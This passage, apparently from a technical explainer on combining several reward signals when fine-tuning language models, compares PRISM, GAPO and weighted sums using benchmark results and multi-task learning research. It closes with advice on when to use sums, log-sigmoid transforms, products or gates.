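| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ScienceQA | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GPQA | 21.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ScienceQA | 83.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GPQA | 27.5% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

PRISM did best in every row, but by a wide margin only for the DeepSeek model, which never used the required format before training. On GPQA, that model used the format 81% of the time after PRISM and 17% after training on the sum. Its accuracy differed much less, at 33.0% and 29.5%. A larger weight on format might have closed much of the gap, but the results include only one version of the sum.

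One of the headline figures also appears to be wrong. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points over the best baseline for Qwen2.5 1.5B, based on an average GPQA score of 58.5. But the three scores in that average have a mean of 47.6, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

PRISM also takes more computation to run. With two rewards, it needs about three times as much because the network has to process three versions of every response at once, although the user needn't wait longer.

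### A warning from multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network for several tasks have had a similar debate. They developed many algorithms for combining the tasks' gradients, including MGDA, and reported that these beat a plain sum of the losses, but two papers from 2022 challenged those reports. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al.) found that an equally weighted sum with the usual regularization matched or beat the more elaborate algorithms. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al.) reached a similar conclusion for sums with tuned weights on language and vision tasks.

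The same could easily be true of GAPO. MGDA stops where some weighted combination of the gradients is zero, and a fixed weighted sum with those weights is stationary at the same point. The gradient method may find good weights faster or follow a better path, but a developer who tunes fixed weights might reach the same point.

None of the experiments with GAPO, PAMA or PRISM described above thoroughly tests the weighted sum. A thorough test would require rewards on a common scale, a fine sweep of weights, several random seeds and the same tuning budget for each method. The comparison of P-GAPO with four fixed weights comes closest, and its result was mixed. In the earlier replication on tool calling, a different gradient-based rule never beat equal weights by more than about one point.

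The warning applies less to transformed rewards. A gradient method usually pursues the same average scores as a weighted sum, so a sum with better weights can match it. Applying a log-sigmoid to the rewards or multiplying them together changes which responses are best, and in general no weights on the raw scores can reproduce that change. The log-sigmoid recipe also beat a sum of raw scores with a tuned weight.

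### Which combination to use

A weighted sum is a sensible default when more of one quality can make up for less of another within a response, as is often true of humor and brevity. It is also less affected than a steep transformation by reward models whose low scores are unreliable. A developer unhappy with the results should first rescale the rewards and try more weights, which takes less work than changing the algorithm.

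If every response has to be acceptable on every quality, the combination should penalize the weakest score. For Bradley-Terry reward models, the log-sigmoid recipe has the best evidence, but it needs a suitable reference score for each prompt. A fixed threshold is simpler but needs scores whose zero means the same thing on every prompt, such as those from a cost model trained on safe and harmful labels.

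Multiplying or gating rewards suits calibrated scores and pass-or-fail checks where one failure makes the response worthless. At least some of the starting policy's responses have to pass all the checks. If very few do, the developer can begin with a sum and switch to a product or gate later.

Gradient methods are worth trying when the rewards' scales keep changing and a sweep takes too much compute. Mixing policies makes most sense when users need to adjust the trade-off after training and the developer has enough compute to run several policies for every response.
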